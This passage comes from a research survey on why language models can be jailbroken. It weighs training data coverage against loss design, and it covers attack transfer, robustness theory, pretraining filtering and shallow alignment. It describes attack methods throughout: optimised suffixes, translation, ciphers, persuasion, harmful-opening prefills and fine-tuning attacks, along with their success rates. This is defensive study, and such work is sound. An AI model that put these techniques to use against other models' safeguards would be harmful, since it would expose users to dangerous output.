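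Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has concentrated on searching for strong attacks and neglected coverage of the range of possible prompts. This would explain why a model can resist an elaborate optimised string and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They say coverage is poor because small datasets can't capture the diversity of open-ended language and because robust learning needs unusually many examples.

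However, the coverage term depends on $\theta$ as well as the data, so a developer might still shrink it by changing the loss.

### Prompts that transfer between models

If jailbreaks come from gaps in the data, models trained on similar data should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to accompany a harmful response in natural language. Most models learn from much of the same text, so they should make similar associations, and a data-specific prompt, such as a translated request, should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt, such as a gibberish suffix from GCG, is unlikely to accompany a harmful response in natural language but triggers one in a particular model, so it should rarely work on others.

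To find data-specific prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses. An ordinary chat model predicts a response from a prompt, but a diffusion model can also start from a harmful response and fill in prompts likely to precede it. They then tested attacks on Llama 3 8B against five other models, including two hardened versions of it. The filled-in prompts transferred much better than GCG's suffixes or Best-of-N, which makes many random changes to spelling and capitalisation.

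The transfer tests in *SoK* fit this division less neatly. They used prompts built on four source models and tried them on three others:

| Attack | Success on new models | Average ratio to success on source model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised to force an agreeable opening | 43% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 36% | 0.90 |
| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 32% | 0.43 |
| Translation | 19% | 0.95 |
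| Best-of-N | 4% | 0.42 |
| Cipher | 4% | 0.14 |

In theory, the optimised attack should be model-specific, yet it succeeded on the new models more often than any other attack. The results fit the theory better when measured by the share of its original success that each attack kept. Translation and persuasion kept nearly all of theirs, while the optimised attack lost more than half. But ciphers, a clear example of a gap in coverage, kept the smallest share. That may be because some of the new models, which had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, could not read the cipher.

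Transfer also doesn't prove that the shared cause is data. *SoK* attributes the optimised attack's success across models to language models' common tendency to continue from an agreeable opening. Models share that tendency partly because they share a pretraining objective.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer a different explanation. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tested them on 20 open-weight models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts, by checking whether prompts that lie close together in one model's internal activations also lie close together in the other's. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs with highly similar representations.

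Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests only. The two models' representations became more alike, and attacks developed against the imitator worked better on the original. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the representations, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise.

A defender of the data view can accept the experiment but dispute the conclusion, because models also learn their representations from data. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, patterns that help prediction but that a small change to the input can disrupt. If every model learns such features from pretraining text, the fault lies in the pretraining data rather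 than the safety data, and adding refusals to the safety data might do little to remove it.

### How close a substitute for real prompts must be

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train on prompts sampled from the diffusion model, a method that made their models considerably harder to jailbreak. They also prove a bound on how far the sampled prompts can mislead the developer. Let $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the harmful responses follow their natural distribution but the prompts come from the diffusion model. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the distance between real and sampled prompts is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over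 harmful responses, then

$$\big|R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the fact that replacing one distribution with another changes the average of any function with values between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the two. Applying this bound to the prompts for each harmful response and then averaging over responses gives the result.

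With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound is 0.6. If the loss is the probability of a harmful answer, a model with a risk of 0.05 on sampled prompts could have a true risk of 0.65. Because this loss is never negative, a sharper inequality halves the bound to 0.3, but the true risk could still be 0.35, seven times the measured risk.

A value of 0.3 may also be optimistic. Hu and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. Total variation compares exact strings, so two distributions over long prompts can be almost at distance 1 even when they express the same requests in slightly different words. The loss that Hu and colleagues actually train on is a difference of log-probabilities, which has no maximum, so a developer would have to clip it for any finite $M$ to apply.

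Even a perfect match would leave a problem, because $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$, like the usual objectives, is an average over prompts. Suppose one harmful prompt in 10,000 uses a cipher, and the diffusion model never writes ciphers but reproduces everything else exactly. The distance is 0.0001, and the bound with $M=1$ is only 0.0002, yet an attacker can send nothing but ciphers. Hu and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately, to use a limited training budget on the most likely triggers. It fits the behavior of ordinary users better than that of attackers who look for rare prompts.

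### Why robustness needs more examples

The claim that robust learning needs more examples comes from research on image classifiers. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved it for a simple problem with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the point is $x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\sigma^2 I)$, which is $\mu$ or $-\mu$ plus Gaussian noise. The vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Each coordinate therefore carries only a weak signal, but the coordinates together identify the class. With high probability, a classifier learned from a single labelled example misclassifies at most 1% of points.

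Now suppose an attacker can move every coordinate by up to $r$. For a fixed $r$ of at most 1/4, and large enough $d$, a number of examples proportional to $r^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough to keep the error under attack to 1%. The matching lower bound holds when $\mu$ is drawn at random and the noise is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. If the number of examples is then below a constant times $r^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, any learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is almost as bad as guessing.

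The square root comes from noise in the classifier's weights. The classifier averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples to get a weight vector $w$, then labels a new point by the sign of its inner product with $w$. The margin in favor of the correct class is about $d$, the squared length of $\mu$. An attacker can reduce that margin by $r$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s $d$ coordinates. With few examples, those coordinates are mostly noise of size about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, so the reduction is about $r\,d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$. This stays below $d$ only if $n$ exceeds roughly $r^2\sqrt{d}$.

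The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but they cancel in the ratio between two dimensions. If $d$ rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and $r$ stays fixed, ordinary classification still needs one example. The number of examples sufficient for robustness rises tenfold, and the lower bound on the number needed rises about 6.7-fold.

The result helps the data view most because its lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, whatever the loss. The proof also uses one perturbation per class that fools any classifier, however it was trained. A shortage of data can therefore produce attacks that transfer across training methods, so an optimised attack that transfers well is consistent with the data view as a whole, even though it doesn't fit the definition of a model-specific prompt.

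However, Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where a change in the model removes the need for extra data. If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers still need many more examples to resist attack. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1 and can learn from one example. In experiments, a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, a set of almost black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

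On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack. It correctly classified about 87% of new images without an attack and 47% with one. On a larger set of house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

These results carry over to jailbreaks only by analogy. A tiny shift in every coordinate resembles a perturbation of embeddings more than a persona or a translation. The theorem also concerns more examples from the same distribution, so it supports collecting more data but not necessarily more varied data. It shows that further examples of a familiar kind can help long after ordinary error is low, contrary to the claim that they are wasted. However, the classifier in the proof gives every example equal weight, unlike gradient descent.

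### Can training cover an unlimited space?

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens. A billion training prompts would cover one in $10^{91}$ of them. Most of these sequences are meaningless, but GCG's suffixes often are too, so a defender can't ignore them. If jailbreak resistance required an example of every attack, no one could collect enough data.

The usual reply is that training only has to cover the kinds of variation among attacks, just as a person who learns to recognise a few disguised requests can recognise others. Good evidence supports this for variation in length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained five models against GCG suffixes of various lengths. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every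 experiment.

They also proved, for a simplified transformer solving regression problems, a bound on error under attack that depends on $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$, where $M_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. With 20-token training, this term is 0.22 for a 20-token attack and 0.55 for a 120-token one, so making the attack six times as long raises the term only about 2.4-fold. The result covers only suffix attacks, and doesn't show that a model trained on suffixes would resist personas.

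In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested variety more directly. They searched for directions that, when added to a model's early activations, change its later activations strongly and in different ways. Some directions produced role play, and others produced code or replies in other languages, although nobody had supplied examples of those attacks. The team then trained the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions.

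In a comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512. Training with a single direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer did worse. SFT on refusals without added directions reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. However, they did not test 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, so the comparison doesn't show that variety is the reason 64 were enough.

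Their wider tests show that a method can work well against one kind of variation and poorly against another. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how usefully it complied with a harmful request. On Qwen2.5 7B, Hu and colleagues' method lowered the score for translated requests from 15.8 to 6.0, but the score for an attack written as code fell only from 23.3 to 19.4. Chen's method lowered these scores to 3.7 and 6.3. Both methods also increased over-refusal, from 5.6% to 15.4% with Hu's method and to 12.5% with Chen's.

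Hu and colleagues report a related result with the number of prompts held constant. Training on sampled prompts that worked well as attacks blocked 78% of new attacks written by a diffusion model, compared with 39% for training on prompts that worked badly.

The reply still assumes that a person or a search can find all the relevant kinds of attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model's resistance can change with its operating state, a source of variation that standard tests had overlooked. Attackers can also combine methods, and 20 ways to disguise a request give about a million combinations even if order is ignored. *Steering Beyond the Support* avoids listing attacks because defences fitted to a fixed set fail on unseen ones. It instead simulates jailbroken activations without using any known attack strategy.

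A convincing test of the reply would leave an entire family of attacks out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this method to test a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It trained the detector on all but one attack family, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each of four families. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. This is an easier problem, because a detector only has to flag a prompt, while a chat model has to refuse a harmful request and still answer a harmless one in the same style.

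For refusal, a researcher could fix the loss and the total number of examples, train one model on 8,000 examples from two families and another on 500 examples from each of 16, then test both on families that neither had seen. If the second model has a clearly lower ASR, and adding families keeps lowering it, then training on more families teaches the model something general. If the two models do equally badly, training on a family protects only against that family.

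The undefended model must be able to understand and answer requests in the missing families, or a low ASR will reflect incompetence. The test also needs harmless requests in the same disguises to rule out blanket refusals, which Maple and colleagues could not do. Attackers should also be free to invent new families after training ends, because a researcher who chooses the missing families in advance can include only known kinds of attack.

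## The case that the choice is badly posed

People reject the choice between objective and data on the basis of two independent arguments. One is that jailbreaks originate in pretraining, which is over before anybody picks a safety loss or writes a refusal. The other is that some changes to a loss are mathematically equivalent to changes to a dataset, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was responsible.

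### Harmful answers that survive safety training

If the reward is finite, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the optimal solution to the RLHF objective can make an answer very unlikely but never impossible. Harmful answers that the model learned from pretraining text therefore keep some probability, and an attacker only has to find a prompt that raises it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar point and looks for a limit that holds for any alignment algorithm and depends only on the reward and the base model.

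Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) turned this view into a theorem in *Mission Impossible*. They split a prompt into a concept (the information it asks for) and a query (the wording around the concept). In "Tell me how to make a cake", the concept is making a cake. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible and that the query only changes how likely each one is. A jailbreak keeps a harmful concept and changes the query.

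Su and colleagues first argue that models learn harmful answers in pretraining. If a share $h$ of the prompts in pretraining text contain harmful concepts, and a model's average error over all prompts is $e$, then its average error on the harmful ones is at most $e/h$. A model that imitates its training text well overall must therefore imitate the harmful part fairly well too, unless $h$ is very small. Meta's developers labelled about 0.2% of the documents used for Llama 2 as harmful. If $h$ is 0.2%, an overall error of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.5 on harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Su and colleagues consider 0.2% a very loose lower bound on $h$.

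Su and colleagues' theorem about jailbreaks, Theorem 2, concerns the model after safety training. A harmful concept has $n$ possible answers, of which $n_h$ are harmful. The model's response to a prompt is a list of $n$ probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a simplex (a triangle if $n=3$). The point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least $p$, and in the safety zone otherwise. They want $p$ to be very small, because an attacker can sample about $1/p$ times and expect one harmful answer.

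They also assume that safety training leaves all the harmful answers possible, and that the attacker is "bounded", meaning that changing the query can move the model's point by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the harmful zone. The model is then safe for this concept only if its point lies more than $\varepsilon$ outside that zone.

The rest of the proof measures how much room is left. The harmful zone's share of the simplex is a binomial sum, which for large $n$ is close to $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

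$$a=\frac{n_h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Widening the zone by $\varepsilon$ raises $a$ to at least $a_\varepsilon=a+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}$ (when $a$ is not negative), so the region that is still safe has a share of at most $1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)$. Training has random elements, so it produces a distribution of possible models and hence of points. Let $\gamma_s$ be the highest density of that distribution in the safe region, relative to a uniform spread over the simplex. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

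$$1-\gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big).$$

For example, if 11 of 101 possible answers are harmful, with $p=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, then $a$ is 2.29 and $a_\varepsilon$ is 2.49, which leaves only 0.6% of the simplex safe. If training is at most ten times as likely as chance to land at any point in that safe region, a jailbreak exists with probability at least 94%.

But safety training is supposed to produce a point in that 0.6%. A method that always did so, with its results spread evenly over that region, would have a $\gamma_s$ of about 158. The bound would then be zero and therefore uninformative. Su and colleagues state that their result holds as long as the models are not concentrated in an extremely safe area.

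The assumption about the attacker is even more important. With the distance used in the proof, a move of $\varepsilon$ can shift $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability onto harmful answers. If $\varepsilon/2$ is at least $p$, every model can be jailbroken, and the proof doesn't need to calculate volumes. Since $p$ is meant to be very small, the assumption comes close to containing the conclusion. The framework doesn't specify how large $\varepsilon$ is for a real model. If a model's answers didn't depend on the wording of a request, its $\varepsilon$ would be zero, and a better loss or wider data might bring a model closer to that. The remedy Su and colleagues propose changes the KL term in the objective.

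### How a prompt could bring the behavior back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proposed a mechanism that would give an attacker this reach. They treat a language model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt $s$ is also evidence about which component is producing the text, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

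$$\frac{\alpha(s)}{1-\alpha(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the attacker writes sentences typical of the bad component, the last ratio grows with each one. Suppose its logarithm grows by at least $\kappa$ per sentence on average. Behavior has a score between $-1$ and $1$, and the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

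$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log 4\Big)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\delta$.

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, a defender gains little by making the bad component rarer. With $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, the bad component's weight is about one in 485 million. At $\kappa=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the component another 485 million times rarer raises that to only 4.4. Choosing the most aligned of 1,000 sampled answers would add 0.7 of a sentence.

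Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and put them in the original model's prompt. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated. A standard aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimate of $\kappa$ was five times smaller in the pretrained model. Safety training may therefore make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture. The tests covered disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, not compliance with dangerous requests. The attack also resembles many-shot prompts and personas much more than ciphers.

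The proof of this theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt and its weight $\alpha$ to be the same for texts of every length. These conditions are stronger than the one in the abstract, which says that the result applies to any behavior with a finite probability. In a model that returns to good behavior with probability 0.9 at each new sentence, whatever came before, ten bad sentences in a row have a probability of one in ten billion. The probability keeps shrinking with length, so no persistently bad component can have a fixed weight. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model, even though the model can still produce any harmful answer. Training on recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal, makes a model behave more like this one.

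So neither theorem shows that the choice of safety loss and safety data is unimportant. That choice affects $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma_s$ in Su's framework, and in Wolf's it affects $\alpha$, $\kappa$ and whether the mixture exists. The theorems support the narrower claim that making harmful answers rare on ordinary prompts is not enough to prevent jailbreaks.

### Filtering and rewriting pretraining text

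If the root is in pretraining, then changing the pretraining text should make models harder to jailbreak. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and trained one model on the raw text and another on only the safest part. For further models they added the harmful text back in altered forms: first rewritten with an explanation of its risks, then turned into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and finally turned into articles that teach a moral lesson. All the models then had instruction tuning that included refusals, followed by a short round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. After that last step, they answered harmful requests at these rates:

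| Pretraining text | ASR |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse, and explaining it made the model better. Maini and colleagues also put a special marker into harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam discarded drafts that the model predicted were likely to lead to the marker. This brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning.

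These large effects show that safety learned in pretraining survives later fine-tuning better, which is a different property from resisting a hostile prompt. The requests were plain, and it was the mathematics training that weakened the models. Before that training, all the models had an ASR near zero, including the one pretrained on raw text.

A later paper by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), did test jailbreaks. The team kept the data sources and the loss the same but introduced the altered text at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, in which case the model saw only safe text. They then optimised GCG suffixes against each model. Under ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to how often the suffixes worked. With SafeBeam decoding, the models that met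 the altered text after 20% or 60% of pretraining were significantly more robust than those that met it at the start or never. That gain depended on the decoding method, which is not part of the training objective or the data.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, since a model that starts on the altered text later also sees less of it. They reply that more altered text did not consistently make models safer, so the timing must have some effect of its own. Two runs with the same loss and data sources can therefore differ in safety because of the order of the data.

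Filtering pretraining data has worked better for limiting what models know than for making them refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology before pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter discarded about 8% of documents. The filtered models knew much less about the topic, and did not recover the knowledge during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best post-training defences failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

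O'Brien and colleagues also tested attacks through the prompt, comparing filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering resisted optimised strings better on average, but circuit breaking was more resistant to a prompt full of example answers. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it, while the circuit-broken ones often failed to. None of these models had been instruction-tuned, so the tests measured whether they could answer factual questions, not whether they would refuse a request.

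They also tested Maini's models and found them vulnerable to prompts filled with harmful examples. They hypothesize that filtering can remove precise knowledge, because it comes from a small number of documents, but not a general tendency such as willingness to comply. A model may even need to have seen harmful behavior to recognise it. This hypothesis fits the table above and limits what the pretraining argument can explain. No jailbreak can extract a dangerous fact that a model never learned, but a model that has learned to follow instructions can follow a harmful one without having seen anything like it.

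Developers now often work on safety in both pretraining and post-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with filtered pretraining text and a separate teacher model for safety during post-training. The filter removed sexual content and personal information, but the developers left detecting individual harms to future versions.

Even if the cause lies in pretraining, the choice between loss and data remains, because pretraining also has a loss and a dataset. Maini's table comes from changing the dataset. But the argument does show that comparing two safety losses, or two safety datasets, covers only some of the possible causes.

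### Changes to a loss that are also changes to data

The second argument applies at any stage of training. Its simplest case is the weight of an example. Suppose a developer gives example $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight of $w_i$. With $N$ examples and $W=\sum_i w_i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\nabla_\theta\ell_i=\frac{W}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_i}{W}\nabla_\theta\ell_i.$$

The sum on the right is the expected gradient when the developer draws examples at random from a dataset with $w_i$ copies of example $i$. The factor $W/N$ only rescales the step, so changing the learning rate can cancel it. With 900 helpful answers and 100 refusals, giving each refusal a weight of 9 has the same average effect as including nine copies of it, even though the weight looks like a change of objective and the copies look like a change of data.

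Maini and colleagues faced a choice between changing the objective and changing the data when they trained a classifier to find harmful text. Most of their examples were harmless, so they multiplied the loss on the harmful ones by a constant, which was 100 for the larger classifiers. They could instead have included each harmful example 100 times in the training data.

The equivalence holds for the average update but not for each step. If training uses one example at a time, a weighted refusal appears in 10% of steps and makes a large update, while a copied refusal appears in 50% of steps and makes a small one. When the updates are rescaled to have the same average, the weighted version's updates have nine times the variance.

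A penalty can also be a dataset in disguise. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's replies:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can't change it. The rest is the SFT loss on replies sampled from the reference model. A developer who adds this penalty with strength $\beta$ has in effect added those replies to the training set with weight $\beta$. If the reference model complies with 5% of disguised harmful requests, and the penalty applies to such requests, then 5% of the examples added for them teach the model to comply.

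Context distillation, which Su and colleagues describe, is a practical example. The developer puts a safety reminder before each prompt and trains the model to give the same replies without it. The developer can formulate this training as a KL loss or as SFT on replies generated with the reminder.

The KL term in RLHF runs in the other direction, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, and averages over the replies of the model being trained. No fixed dataset can replace it, because those replies change during training. The direction also matters for safety. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and training drives that towards zero while keeping the relative probabilities of all other answers the same, the forward penalty grows without limit, but the RLHF penalty never exceeds about 0.01.

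In reinforcement learning, the objective goes further and produces part of the data. For a reward $r$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the gradient for raising the probability of the model's own replies, weighted by the reward. A different reward or a different $\beta$ changes the model, and the changed model writes different replies in the next step. Two developers who start from the same prompts and the same model but differ in either setting will soon be training on different text. The same feedback made RePULSe, which searches for low-scoring replies, hard to classify.

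### Where the equivalence breaks down

Weighting a training example multiplies the gradient from that example. If the training set has no requests written in a cipher, there is no gradient from them to multiply, and there are no examples to copy. A developer also can't create recovery examples by putting more weight on tokens in ordinary refusals, because those refusals have no harmful opening to recover from. Weighting can still affect responses to unseen prompts indirectly, through the way the model generalises, but it can't specify what those responses should be.

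Weights may not matter much even for prompts that are in the training data. If a network is large enough to fit every example almost perfectly, its loss on each one is close to zero. The weighted total is then close to zero for any positive weights, so the weights no longer favor one such solution over another. Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded over further passes through the data. Some forms of regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. Safety fine-tuning often makes only a few passes, so the weights may still have an effect when it stops. The effect of duplicating an example should fade in the same way, since copies add nothing new to fit. New examples are different because they rule out some of the solutions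 that fit the old ones.

The equivalence also fails in the other direction. SFT raises the probability of the texts in its dataset and lowers the probability of other texts only as a side effect. DPO lowers the probability of a particular rejected response, which is like giving that response a negative weight. Changing an SFT dataset can't reproduce this, because a text can't appear in it a negative number of times.

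The claim that the choice is badly posed is right about how much each example counts and about replies that the model writes during training. It is wrong about inputs that no example covers and about explicit penalties on bad answers, where the objective and the data differ in ways an experiment can measure.

### A rule for attributing a change

The equivalences suggest counting the distinct prompts and replies as the data, and everything that determines how much each one matters, including the number of copies, as the objective. If two runs share the same starting model, number of updates, training order, method of generating replies, attack and judge, a change in ASR between them can then be attributed as follows.

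| What differs between the runs | Credit goes to | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, weights or copies, with the same distinct texts | Objective | Over-refusal has not risen to match |
| Distinct texts, with the same loss | Data | Refusals have the same total weight in both runs |
| Objective, in a run that writes its own replies | Objective, possibly through the new replies | SFT on replies saved from each run |
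| Both loss and texts | Neither alone | Four runs, one for each combination |

Developers who add new texts can easily forget to check what else changes in the data. Adding 1,000 refusals of disguised requests widens coverage but also increases the share of refusals, and the larger share alone could lower the attack success rate (ASR). Replacing 1,000 old refusals with the new ones is safer because it keeps the share constant.

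When models are trained on replies they generate themselves, the developer can save the replies produced under each objective and train a fresh model on each set, using the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. If the two new models differ in attack success rate as much as the original models did, the objectives probably affected it by changing the training text. The test is imperfect because SFT doesn't apply the original penalties on low-scoring replies.

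When both loss and texts differ, let $A_{00}$ be the ASR with the old loss and old data, $A_{10}$ with only the loss changed, $A_{01}$ with only the data changed, and $A_{11}$ with both changed. The part of the improvement that neither change produces alone is

$$I=A_{10}+A_{01}-A_{00}-A_{11}.$$

If the four rates are 60%, 50%, 40% and 10%, the new loss alone lowers the ASR by 10 points, the new data alone lowers it by 20, and combining them lowers it by another 20. Those last 20 points can't be attributed to either change alone, and a researcher who ran only the first and last models could credit all 50 to whichever change they preferred. The interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in points or as ratios. With rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, $I$ is $-10$ points, which suggests that the two changes interfere with each other, yet each halves the ASR whether or not the other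 is present.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to this design by comparing an unprotected model, a filtered one, a circuit-broken one and one with both protections. The model with both resisted prompts full of examples better than the model with filtering alone. But circuit breaking adds both a new loss and new training examples, so the comparison separates the effects of two training stages, not those of the objective and the data. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment belongs in the last row of the table for a similar reason. Razin and colleagues' two remedies for DPO are easier to classify, since the added SFT term belongs in the first row and the filtered pairs in the second.

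Four runs are often too few. If chance differences between training runs give each ASR a standard error of 3 points, then $I$, which combines four of them, has a standard error of 6. That is precise enough to detect a joint effect of 20 points, but not one of 5.

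## Why refusal sits in the first few tokens of a reply

Forced openings are probably the jailbreak whose cause researchers understand best, and both sides of the argument cite the results. These attacks exploit shallow alignment, because after its opening words a chat model behaves much like the pretrained model it came from.

### The measurements from 2024

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named and measured this problem in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Their measurements come mainly from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are now several generations old.

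They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. They then ran every answer through a chat model and its pretrained base model, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token at each position $k$:

$$D_k=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big].$$

The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

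A second experiment shows why such a small change can look like success. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Llama 2's chat version opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the requests. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on plain requests even if its safety training does little more than make such phrases likely.

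Attackers can exploit the dependence of refusal on the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. This attack did not always require access to a model's weights, because Anthropic at the time offered an interface that let users write the start of Claude's replies.

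Fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker retrains the model, are also evidence that refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. Longer fine-tuning with the ordinary loss raised the rate to 88.9%, but it was only 4.6% with a loss that strongly kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones.

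### What recovery examples changed

To push refusal deeper, Qi and colleagues wrote recovery examples. They paired 256 harmful requests $x$ with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, then minimised the usual SFT loss on the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives a plain refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers, to preserve its usefulness. These are the attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat:

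| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as intended.

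The gains on GCG matter because no training example contained an optimised suffix. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, so the search achieves less against a model that can recover from such an opening.

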